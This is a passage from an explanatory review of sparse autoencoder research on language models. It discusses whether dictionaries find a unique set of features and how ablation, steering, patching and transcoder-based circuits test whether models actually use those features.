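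Some of the linked groups were more complicated than simple splits, because a latent in the larger dictionary could be similar to several in the smaller one, as if it combined them. For example, it might stand for "blue square" where the smaller dictionary had separate latents for "blue" and "square". As in the two-dimensional example, training for sparsity favors such combinations, and a larger dictionary has more room for them.

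### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 directions that a first SAE had learned from GPT-2. The meta-SAE learned to rebuild each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents.

The meta-SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts associated with science, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy, and words starting with a capital E. It broke a latent for the Android operating system into parts associated with mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. To test whether these breakdowns were informative, the researchers gave a language model the labels of a latent's parts and asked it to choose the latent from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a similarly small dictionary trained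 directly on GPT-2's activations.

Many latents in a large dictionary can therefore be partly described using latents from a smaller one. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The breakdown also doesn't show that GPT-2 builds "Einstein" out of these parts. The model could have a separate variable for Einstein whose direction overlaps with that of "scientist" because later layers should treat Einstein much like other scientists. And like the original SAE, the meta-SAE relies on the assumption that the best description is a sparse one.

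*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives another reason why splitting is poor evidence about the model, for dictionaries with an L1 penalty. A latent for "both" lowers the penalty in the two-dimensional example, and so does a separate latent for any activation that two latents with different directions reconstruct together. In the limit, an optimal dictionary can therefore have one latent for every activation in its training data, whatever the model's own variables are.

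Dorrell also considers a general feature such as "dog" and a specific one such as "labrador", which is active only when "dog" is. Unless their directions are identical, they can't both remain in an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty. Splitting "dog" into breeds makes the latents mutually exclusive, which lowers the penalty. So if a general latent disappears, that doesn't show that the model lacks the general concept. These results are for an idealised version of dictionary learning with no restrictions on the encoder, and some real SAEs don't have an L1 penalty.

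### The wrong number of active latents

Even with the seed and size fixed, the choice of L0 can change what nearly every latent represents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with five features at right angles to one another in 20 dimensions. Each feature was present 40% of the time, so two were present on average, and one feature tended to occur with each of the other four. With an L0 of 2, a BatchTopK SAE learned all five correctly.

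They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct answer, but training moved the SAE away from it. Each of the other four latents picked up some of the direction of the feature it tended to occur with. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the latents picked up a negative amount of that direction instead. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component for Harry Potter just because the two rarely occur together.

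The reason is that a mixed latent can partly make up for a missing one. In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, the researchers set L0 to 5. The trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73 even though its latents were wrong, compared with 4.88 for the dictionary with the true features. The researchers also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so some small change to it always lowers the error. Comparing SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given low L0 would therefore lead researchers to reject the correct one.

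Feature hedging is a related problem, in which an SAE has too few latents to represent correlated features separately, so it mixes them. Suppose the features "dog" and "labrador" have directions at right angles, each has strength 1 when present, and a quarter of tokens about dogs are about labradors. The SAE has only one latent for both features. If the latent points exactly along "dog", the average squared error on these tokens is 0.25. If it tilts about 17 degrees towards "labrador", it no longer matches either feature exactly, but the error falls to about 0.17.

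Setting L0 too high also caused mixing in the test with 50 features, although many latents remained correct. Lowering L0 from 20 to the true value of 11 during training let the SAE learn the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the dictionary. Latents that mix features share components, which makes their directions more similar. In the artificial data, the average similarity between pairs of latents was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 they chose this way matched the one that performed best at detecting concepts from a few latents. The method is a useful guide, but it depends on the model's features being nearly at right angles to each other. If the model gives related concepts similar directions, the dictionary with the least similar latents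 may not be the most accurate.

### The case for one set of features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the most developed argument that there is one set to find. They start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the model's representation exactly equals the sum of feature directions, each weighted by its feature's strength. There are M features, their strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any input. The directions must also be different enough that no combination of up to 2K of them comes close to cancelling out. Two different sets of strengths, each with at most K above zero, therefore can't produce the same representation, because the difference between them would be a combination of at most 2K directions that cancels out exactly.

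Their uniqueness theorem needs one more condition, which they call richness. Every set of K features must sometimes occur together, with strengths that vary enough that the resulting activations don't all fit into a few simpler patterns. Under these conditions, any other dictionary that rebuilds every representation exactly, and whose directions are also different enough, needs at least K active latents. If it has M latents and uses at most K at a time, it must be the same dictionary, except possibly for the order of its latents. If it has fewer than M latents, it must use at least 2K of them for some input.

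The two-dimensional example isn't rich, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. Its features always have a strength of 1, so their combination is always (1,1), and one extra latent can represent it. If the strengths varied, activations such as (1, 0.3) and (0.4, 1) would also occur. No single latent could rebuild them all, so the advantage of a latent for "both" would disappear.

Real language may not be rich in this sense either, because many features exclude each other. For example, a token can't be both a complete English word and a punctuation mark. The theorem also doesn't rule out other exact dictionaries that are larger than M and use K or more latents at a time.

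No SAE has room for every feature, so Peng and colleagues proved a second result, the recovery principle, for dictionaries with m latents, where m is less than M. It requires K to be set correctly and the loss to be within a constant factor of the best possible. It also requires each feature to occur sometimes without any given other feature, and the strengths of active features to vary over a full range. The dictionary then recovers feature i whenever

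pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the feature is present, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones, instead of starting afresh with a new set.

The theorem guarantees recovery of only a few features relative to the dictionary's size. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows with the square root of the dictionary's size, so a dictionary 32 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about 6 times as many. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

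### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama. These models turn a whole text into a single vector, which a search engine, for example, can compare with others. The team trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of these vectors and set the threshold for a match at a similarity of 0.7.

The researchers first predicted that many latents in a small dictionary would have matches in every larger one. When they compared the latents' directions, 73% of latents in the Google model's 4,096-latent dictionary and 69% in the Llama-based model's had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they compared the texts that activated the latents, the figures were 60% and 66%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

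The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different texts would share the features common in both sets of texts. Between 26 and 59% of directions matched across pairs of training sets, including one pair in which only one set drew on Wikipedia. For comparison, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, with a median of 1%. Similar training texts alone are therefore unlikely to explain the agreement between the SAEs.

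Finally, they predicted that a general feature could split as dictionaries grew but would return once a dictionary was large enough to hold both it and its special cases. They tested this on word beginnings, places and species. Recovery was best on average in the two largest dictionaries. For the Google model, the table shows what share of words with each beginning activated the best latent for "starts with a".

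| Latents in dictionary | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on most of those words in place of the general latent. Each pointed mostly towards its two-letter beginning but partly towards "starts with a". Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. The largest dictionary again had a general latent, alongside latents for the two-letter beginnings. But the dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest ones, so too low an L0 may have caused most of the dip.

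The theory promises less about general and specific features than about independent ones. Suppose the specific feature, with strength w and direction c, occurs only with the general one, which has strength z and direction a. For any positive number t,

za + wc = (z + tw)a + w(c − ta)

Both sides give the same activation, and the two features are active on the same inputs in both. The theory therefore determines when "labrador" should be active, but not which direction it should have. This matters to anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour by adding that direction.

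### Where the evidence conflicts

The two sides' results are more alike than their conclusions. Peng and colleagues also retrained three of their dictionaries for the Google model from different seeds. The share of directions that matched fell from 92% with 512 latents to 87% with 4,096 and 54% with 32,768. Paulo and Belrose concluded from the same decline that SAEs diverge as they grow. But the number of matching latents rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856, so a larger dictionary can recover more reproducible features even as they make up a smaller share of it.

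The unmatched latents are harder to interpret. On the atomic theory, they would be rare features that a particular run happened to include, or mixtures that a larger dictionary would separate. Some evidence fits this, since unstable latents in GPT-2 were active less often on average. But Paulo and Belrose also found a significant number of unmatched latents that were active more often than those shared by all nine dictionaries, which a theory based on frequency doesn't readily explain.

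The conflict is clearest for latents like "Einstein". Leask and colleagues take its decomposition as evidence that larger dictionaries won't converge on a set of basic units. Peng and colleagues' account would make it a molecule that appears because the dictionary is too small or too sparse. The GPT-2 experiment gives this second account some support, because the dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 latents while their L0 stayed between 35 and 44. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew, and in the largest, the latents for different word beginnings had become almost perpendicular. Repeating the meta-SAE experiment on large dictionaries with a higher L0 would be a good test of the two accounts.

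Raising L0 doesn't fully solve the problem, though. In the studies of Pythia and GPT-2, dictionaries with more active latents agreed less across seeds. When Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 in their dictionary of 4,096 for the Google model, the share of latents that persisted at every larger size fell from 73% to 59%. If L0 has to suit both the model and the dictionary size, researchers need a reliable way to choose it before they can call a set of latents correct.

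The theory also assumes that each activation is exactly a sum of features, while SAEs for language models leave much of the activation unexplained. Some of the unexplained part may be rare features, but some may have a form the theory doesn't cover. The matches are also approximate. At a similarity of 0.7, only about half of a direction's squared length lies along its match, so a persistent latent could still be a mixture of features.

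Embedding models are easier to study in one respect, because a single vector summarises a whole text. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual streams of language models next. Researchers could then also check whether the latents that persist across sizes and seeds are the ones that later layers respond to. Embeddings don't allow this test because an embedding is the model's final output, so no later layer uses it.

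## Does the model use the features that a dictionary finds?

A latent can reappear at every seed and dictionary size without affecting what the model does. Later layers can respond to a latent, so researchers can test for an effect by changing the latent during a run and observing the output.

Correlations can't show whether the model uses a feature, because an activation can contain information that no later layer uses. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a minimal example in which two coordinates of an activation are always equal on ordinary inputs, but the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate still predicts the output perfectly on those inputs, so a latent along it would look like the variable behind the model's answer, even though raising that coordinate alone doesn't change the output.

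### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes a latent's contribution, usually by setting its strength to zero or to its average over many inputs. It tests whether the output depends on the latent on an input where the latent is naturally active. Steering adds the latent's direction to the activation or holds ("clamps") the latent at a chosen strength, often far above any natural value. It tests whether the latent can change the output. Patching gives the latent the strength it has on another input. The model produces that strength by itself, though perhaps never together with the rest of the activation.

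Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure the result of a patch as an indirect effect. Suppose the model reads "The teacher", and m is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The experimenter gives one latent the strength it has on "The teachers" and lets the later layers run:

indirect effect = m(with the patched latent) − m(without the patch)

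If m rises from −2 to −0.5, the indirect effect is 1.5, and the latent carries some of the information about whether the subject is plural.

All three interventions have to deal with the reconstruction error. Write h for the activation, z for the list of latent strengths, D for the matrix of latent directions, b for the constant and e for the error, so that h = b + Dz + e. An experimenter who changes z to z′ and gives the model b + Dz′ has also deleted e. Suppose that using the reconstruction lowers the probability of the right answer from 80% to 70%, and removing one latent as well lowers it to 68%. Comparing 68% with 80% would credit the latent with six times its real effect. The remedy, which Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend, is to put the error back:

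h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

If z′ equals z, the edit has no effect. To ablate latent i, the experimenter subtracts zᵢdᵢ, its strength times its direction, from the original activation.

This edit isolates the latent's contribution, but it may produce an activation that the model couldn't reach naturally. The error can also contain part of the concept that the latent represents. Ablation would then leave that part in place and understate how much the model relies on the concept.

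### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

In the best-known intervention, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest observed strength, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Clamping a latent for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

Their experiments with computer code are more informative, because it is easier to predict what should change. One latent was active on a variable that a programmer had misspelled as "rihgt", in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in English prose. It was also active on division by zero and other errors. Clamping it to three times its maximum on correct code made Sonnet predict an error message. Clamping it to a large negative value on faulty code made Sonnet predict the output that the corrected program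 would have given.

Another latent was active on functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. The researchers clamped it while Sonnet processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet output 3, with an explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

Templeton and colleagues chose these labels by looking at text where the latents were active, then intervened on text where they were inactive. The labels still predicted the effects, which the researchers called compelling evidence that the labels match how the model uses the latents. The addition result is particularly hard to dismiss as general disruption, because the model's wrong answer is the one addition would give. But strengths of three to ten times the maximum never occur in normal use, so these experiments show what later layers do when a latent is extremely strong and don't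 show how much those layers rely on it at ordinary strengths.

Ablation is a better test of whether the model uses a feature. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", removed each active latent in turn, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are roughly the concepts a person would go through to reach the answer.

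Looking only at the most active latents would have missed most of these steps. The Lakers latent was the 70th most active over the whole prompt, the California latent the 97th and the Los Angeles latent the 162nd. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. The researchers had much more success with attribution, which estimates the effect of an ablation from the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves slightly in each direction:

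attribution of latent i = zᵢ × (dᵢ · gradient)

Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest effects.

The researchers then changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers latents still had the largest effects on the answer "Boston", while the California and Los Angeles latents now had little effect. A latent that was only generally related to the subject would probably have affected both answers.

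Templeton and colleagues called the example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they used other alternatives to "Sacramento", the method sometimes pointed to latents for trivia questions or places in general. For some other prompts, they found mostly latents for the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between. They suspected that the relevant computation in those cases happened before or after the one layer they studied.

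### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues avoided the restriction to one layer by training SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They treated the latents and the reconstruction errors as parts of the model's computation and looked for a circuit, a small set of these parts that accounts for a given behaviour. Testing each latent separately would have taken too long, so they estimated indirect effects from gradients. They averaged the gradient over ten points between a latent's original and patched values to make the estimates more accurate.

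Their main test was subject–verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" even though "managers" is closer. To test a circuit C, they set everything outside it to its average value and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the full model's average score and m(∅) is its score with everything set to the average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit preserves all of the model's performance on the task. Because the earliest latents mostly handle particular words, which differed between the sentences used to find the circuits and those used to test them, the researchers measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards.

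Averaged over four versions of the task, fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing a few of the circuit's parts from the full model eliminated its performance on the task, but getting the same result with neurons required removing hundreds. People also rated the latents as much more interpretable than neurons.

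Some of that advantage comes from the error terms. An error term is a whole vector and can contain many features, whereas a neuron is a single number. Leaving out the residual stream's error terms made the circuits much worse, while leaving out those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The circuit the researchers describe in most detail, for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, has 86 parts. Some latents detect the subject's number, others detect the start of the clause, and others promote a singular or plural verb. This procedure is intelligible, but the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the performance.

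Marks and colleagues then tested whether people could use such latents to remove an unwanted cue. They trained a classifier on the model's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which gender predicted profession perfectly. The data therefore gave no indication of which of the two the classifier should learn. In a procedure the researchers call SHIFT, a person examined the latents that influenced the classifier's answers and removed the ones that seemed irrelevant to profession. The table gives accuracy on balanced data, where guessing would score about 50% in the first two columns.

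| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier performed worst on. The original classifier had mostly learned gender, and removing latents chosen by their apparent meaning largely corrected this without any balanced training data.

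This is good evidence that the classifier relied on these latents to reach its answer. But the researchers built that classifier, so the result doesn't show that Pythia relies on the same latents when it predicts text. The idea also did poorly as a general measure of dictionaries in Chanin's tests on synthetic data.

### Latents whose effects vary

If a latent is a variable in the model, we might expect removing it to have a similar effect each time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Gemma-2-2B with three SAEs of about 65,000 latents each, trained on the residual stream after layer 12.

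The researchers compared two kinds of latent. "Value-like" latents are tied to fixed information, such as a city's country, and they took these from the latents that RAVEL's mask had selected. "Pointer-like" latents support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. They identified these by looking for latents that were active on nearly all prompts of one type, whatever the words.

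They first checked that the pointer-like latents matter by removing each group at the last token of the prompt while keeping the reconstruction error. For comparison, they removed equally many other latents with similar frequency and average strength, in 20 random trials. All the test questions were ones that the unmodified model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. These are the results for the TopK SAE:

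| Task | Latents removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without similar latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a pattern | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Give the label for certain trigger words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Complete a rule with invented words | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The Matryoshka SAE gave similar results. The ReLU SAE's latents had smaller effects, but in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing the selected latents did more damage than removing similar ones. The researchers had selected these latents only because they were active, so the comparison is strong evidence that the model uses at least some of them.

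Hoang and colleagues next removed one latent at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the model's logits changed. Logits are the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The runs with and without the latent both used the SAE's reconstruction, so the latent was the only difference between them. To see whether a latent's effects point the same way, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity between all pairs of changes. This average is 1 if every removal shifts the logits in the same direction and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. They also looked for more complicated patterns, such as effects that stay within a few dimensions.

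Consistent effects were rare. The pointer-like groups contained 239 latents, counting a latent once for each task it served. Only three had effects along a single direction, and another three had effects within a few dimensions. The rest had effects that were diffuse or fit no pattern. Among value-like latents with enough data, effects followed a single direction for 5 of 7,715 in the ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in the TopK SAE and 6 of 1,750 in the Matryoshka SAE. Between 14% and 36% had at least some low-dimensional structure.

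The effects of pointer-like latents should vary between prompts. A latent that helps the model copy a word should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. If it represents where to copy from, it could have a consistent effect on the next step of the computation even though its effect on the logits varies. These results are therefore a problem for anyone who wants to steer with a single direction, but they are only weak evidence that the latents aren't variables in the model.

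The results for value-like latents are harder to assess. Removing a latent for "France" could reasonably favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another. But RAVEL's mask selected 12,900 latents in the ReLU SAE for a single attribute of cities, and many of these probably have little to do with countries.

### A match that is never active

A latent can point in the right direction but activate at the wrong times. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) looked for such cases in a toy network that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and learned to represent 22 of the features.

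Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each on this network, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13. Each feature's match was the latent with the most similar direction, and a similarity of at least 0.90 counted as recovery. Bal then presented each feature alone, checked whether its latent was active, and removed the latent to see how specific the effect was:

specificity = (drop in the target feature's output) / (average change in the other features' outputs)

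A specificity of 1 would mean that removing the latent affects the target no more than anything else.

The good SAE recovered all 22 features, with a median specificity of about 134, but two of the matching latents were never active when their feature was present. The poor SAE recovered 18 features, with a median of about 68, and three matching latents were never active. The similarities in these five cases ranged from 0.986 to 0.9998, so a stricter threshold would not have helped much. (The audit's headline figure of 77% comes from an earlier run of the poor SAE and counts the nearest latent for all 22 features, whether or not it reached 0.90.)

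All five cases have the same cause. The toy network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. A latent's strength can't be negative, so the latent was active for one feature and inactive for the other. Removing it when the other feature was present had no effect, but subtracting its direction raised that feature's output, with a specificity of 310 in one case. A latent can therefore steer a feature very well even when it can't detect it.

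The result depends on matching latents to features without regard to sign. A latent that points the opposite way from a feature would not normally count as finding it, and a matching rule that took sign into account would have excluded all five. The audit is therefore better evidence against judging latents by their directions alone than against SAEs. Bal also says that the counts come from one training run per SAE.

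Bal applied the same test to a public SAE for GPT-2, using 83 topics such as astronomy, law and beekeeping. Nobody knows the true directions for these topics, so Bal estimated each one from eight sentences about the topic and eight others, and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Only seven topics had a matching latent, and one of the seven latents was never active on its topic. The median specificity was 1.63, so removing a latent typically changed predictions for its topic only slightly more than for other topics. With seven cases and such rough estimates of the directions, the low specificity could be due to poor matches as easily as poor latents.

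### What correlations predict about interventions

Researchers often choose latents by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour, then use those latents to change the behaviour. Guo and colleagues ask whether any score of how closely a latent tracks a behaviour can predict what happens when the latent is used to change it.

In general it can't, for a simple reason. Suppose a model's natural activations all have the form (t, 0). The output could be x₁, or it could be x₁ + 5x₂. Both formulas fit every natural activation equally well, so no statistic that researchers compute from natural activations and outputs can tell them apart. But adding 1 to the second coordinate changes the output by 0 under the first formula and by 5 under the second. The gradient distinguishes the two immediately. For an edit that changes the activation h by Δ(h), Guo and colleagues estimate the average effect on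 the output F as

α = average over prompts of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

where ∇F(h) is the gradient of the output at h. They compare this with the prediction of a linear probe, fitted to how the latent's activity and the output vary together.

They prove that the difference between the two predictions has exactly three parts. The first arises when other parts of the activation vary with the latent in natural text but not in the intervention, as in the example of two equal coordinates. The second arises when the size of the edit is correlated with the model's sensitivity across prompts. Suppose a latent has strength 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, and the output responds to it, at a rate of 1, only where it is present. Removing the latent changes its strength by −0.5 on average, and the average sensitivity is 0.5. Multiplying these averages predicts that the output will change by −0.25, but the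 true average change is −0.5. The third part arises when the output is a curved function of the activation, so a line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the function's slope at any one prompt.

They tested this on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting numbers. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and ran the interventions on 1,755 others. They chose some of the directions with FDFI, a recent method for measuring feature importance that Guo helped to develop. For these directions, the gradient's estimate was typically 3 to 5% as large as the probe's. When they steered by small amounts, the actual effects matched the gradient's estimate almost exactly.

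When ablating a single latent had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17 to 35%. The probe's figures look worse than guessing because it read only the last token, where many latents were never active. For those latents it predicted no change, which counted as wrong. A probe that read every token would avoid much of this problem, but Guo and colleagues found that such probes still overestimated the effects overall.

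In one example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that FDFI ranked first hardly changed this probability. Removing the latent it ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, though that edit was a quarter as large.

Gradients also give poor estimates of the effects of strong steering. When Guo and colleagues steered with a latent at its maximum observed strength, the gradient predicted the direction of nearly all effects. At five times the maximum, the real effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size. The Golden Gate experiment used ten times the maximum, so its results may be weak evidence of the latent's role at normal strength.

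### When a successful patch misleads

In the first section's three-coordinate example, a positive review gives the activation (2,0,1), a neutral one gives (0,0,0), and the verdict is the sum of the second and third coordinates. The misleading latent points along v = (1,1,0)/√2. To patch it, an experimenter measures how far apart the two reviews are along v:

v · [(2,0,1) − (0,0,0)] = 2/√2 = √2

and moves the neutral activation that far along v:

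(0,0,0) + √2 · (1,1,0)/√2 = (1,1,0)

The verdict rises from 0 to 1, as it would for a positive review, although the third coordinate is still zero. Copying each coordinate separately reveals the problem.

| Copied from the positive review | Neutral activation becomes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (2,0,0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (0,0,0) | 0 |
| Third coordinate | (0,0,1) | 1 |
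| Component along the latent | (1,1,0) | 1 |

The reviews differ in the first coordinate, which does not affect the verdict. The patch adds half of that difference to the second coordinate, which does affect the verdict but is otherwise always zero.

Ablation is also misleading. Removing the latent's component from the positive review gives (2,0,1) − (1,1,0) = (1,−1,1), and the verdict falls from 1 to 0. The latent now appears both necessary and sufficient for a positive verdict, but the model doesn't use it in its normal computation.

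Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, identified this problem and called it an interpretability illusion. In their terms, the patch activates a "dormant parallel pathway" by using a direction disconnected from the output. They concluded that patching needs further evidence, not that it is useless. In a real model, nobody knows the right coordinates in advance, but an experimenter can try to split a latent's direction into a part that later layers ignore and a part that affects them. If the latent is the model's variable, patching only the part that affects later layers should still work. In the example, this does nothing because the second coordinate is zero in both reviews.

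Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. It is easy to construct such a case. Suppose a review that mentions a famous actor gives the activation (1,−1), other reviews give (0,0), and the verdict is the sum of the coordinates. The first coordinate registers the actor and pushes the verdict up, while the second pushes it down by the same amount. This is a correct account of the model. But the first coordinate's direction can be split as

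(1,0) = ½(1,−1) + ½(1,1)

The reviews differ along (1,−1), which doesn't affect the verdict, and never along (1,1), which does. So a good description of the first coordinate has both signs of an illusion.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how they trained and evaluated their directions. The reply is convincing about the definition, since a test that rejects correct explanations can't be decisive. But it doesn't remove the danger in the three-coordinate example, where the latent isn't connected to the coordinate the model actually uses.

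It is unclear how often SAE latents have this problem. The dispute was mainly about methods such as DAS, which search for a direction that makes a patch succeed. An SAE is usually trained only to reconstruct activations, so it should be less likely to combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one. But if an experimenter tries thousands of latents and keeps those with the largest effects, that selection could favour latents that combine the two by chance.

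### When a used feature looks idle

Ablation can also miss a latent that the model uses. Suppose two latents each have strength 1 on positive reviews, and the verdict is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either one leaves the verdict at 1, so each looks unused, but removing both lowers it to 0. The gradient is misleading in the same way, because a small decrease in either strength also leaves the verdict at 1. Patching either latent into a neutral review does show its effect, since the verdict rises from 0 to 1.

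Dictionaries add to the difficulty because they often spread one concept over several latents. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had eleven latents for San Francisco, so removing one might leave most of the model's information about the city intact. Absorption can instead lead an experimenter to overestimate a concept's effect. If the latent for "short" also carries "starts with S", removing it disturbs both, and the experimenter might attribute the whole effect to the word.

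Removing groups of latents, as Hoang and colleagues did, helps with both redundancy and splitting. But a group result doesn't show that each member matters, and deleting many latents at once is more likely to produce an unnatural activation than deleting one, so their comparison with groups of similar latents was important.

### Which controls support which claim

The right control depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The table draws on Lamsiyah and colleagues' recommendations, and all the interventions in it keep the reconstruction error.

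| Claim | Test | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| The latent carries information about a property | Predict the property from the latent on new text | Similar text without the property |
| The latent can change the output | Steer with it | Random directions of equal length, several strengths, effects on unrelated outputs |
| The output depends on the latent here | Ablate it at its natural strength | Latents of similar frequency and strength, and group ablation if nothing happens |
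| The latent holds a particular variable | Patch it from an input that differs only in that variable | Other properties should stay the same |
| The model normally reaches its answer through the latent | Follow the effect through later layers | Patch the ignored and effective parts of the direction separately, and block the proposed route |

By these standards, the Golden Gate experiment supports the second claim. The Kobe Bryant ablations support the third for one prompt, and the change of question adds some support for the fourth. Ferrando and colleagues' study of known and unknown entities came closer to supporting the last, because they blocked a direction at its source and also found attention heads that responded to it.

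The last claim is the hardest to establish because it is about the unmodified model, and every intervention modifies the model. Suppose a latent for "California" leads to the answer "Sacramento" by activating a particular later latent. Removing the first latent should then weaken the second, and restoring only the second should bring back the answer. A latent that changes the output through a route the unmodified model doesn't use would be unlikely to pass both tests.

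## Do circuits drawn with features follow the model's own steps?

To show that "California" leads to "Sacramento" through some later latent, a researcher has to work out how one latent affects another. This is difficult with SAEs because there is usually an MLP between two of them. The MLP's nonlinear neurons mix everything they receive, so the effect of "California" on the later latent depends on everything else in the activation.

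Since 2024, researchers have often avoided this problem by replacing the MLP with a transcoder, which takes the MLP's input x and predicts its output y through sparse latents. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but its loss compares the result with y instead of x. Each latent describes a step of computation, because it detects something in the MLP's input and adds a direction to the MLP's output. If one latent writes direction d and a later one reads along w, the strength of the direct connection between them is w · d, which is the same for every prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used this property to separate the parts of a circuit that depend on the input from those that don't.

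Anthropic extended the idea with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. A CLT latent reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If fₖ is the list of latent strengths at layer k, and D(k,n) holds the directions that those latents write to layer n, the predicted output of layer n is

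ŷₙ = D(1,n)f₁ + D(2,n)f₂ + … + D(n,n)fₙ

Models often strengthen the same feature over many layers, and a CLT can represent the whole chain with one latent.

Substituting the CLT for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also keep the original model's attention patterns and rescaling factors, and add back the CLT's errors as constants. This local replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, each equal to the earlier latent's strength times a fixed weight. An attribution graph shows the latents as nodes and these contributions as arrows, from the prompt's tokens to the model's answer.

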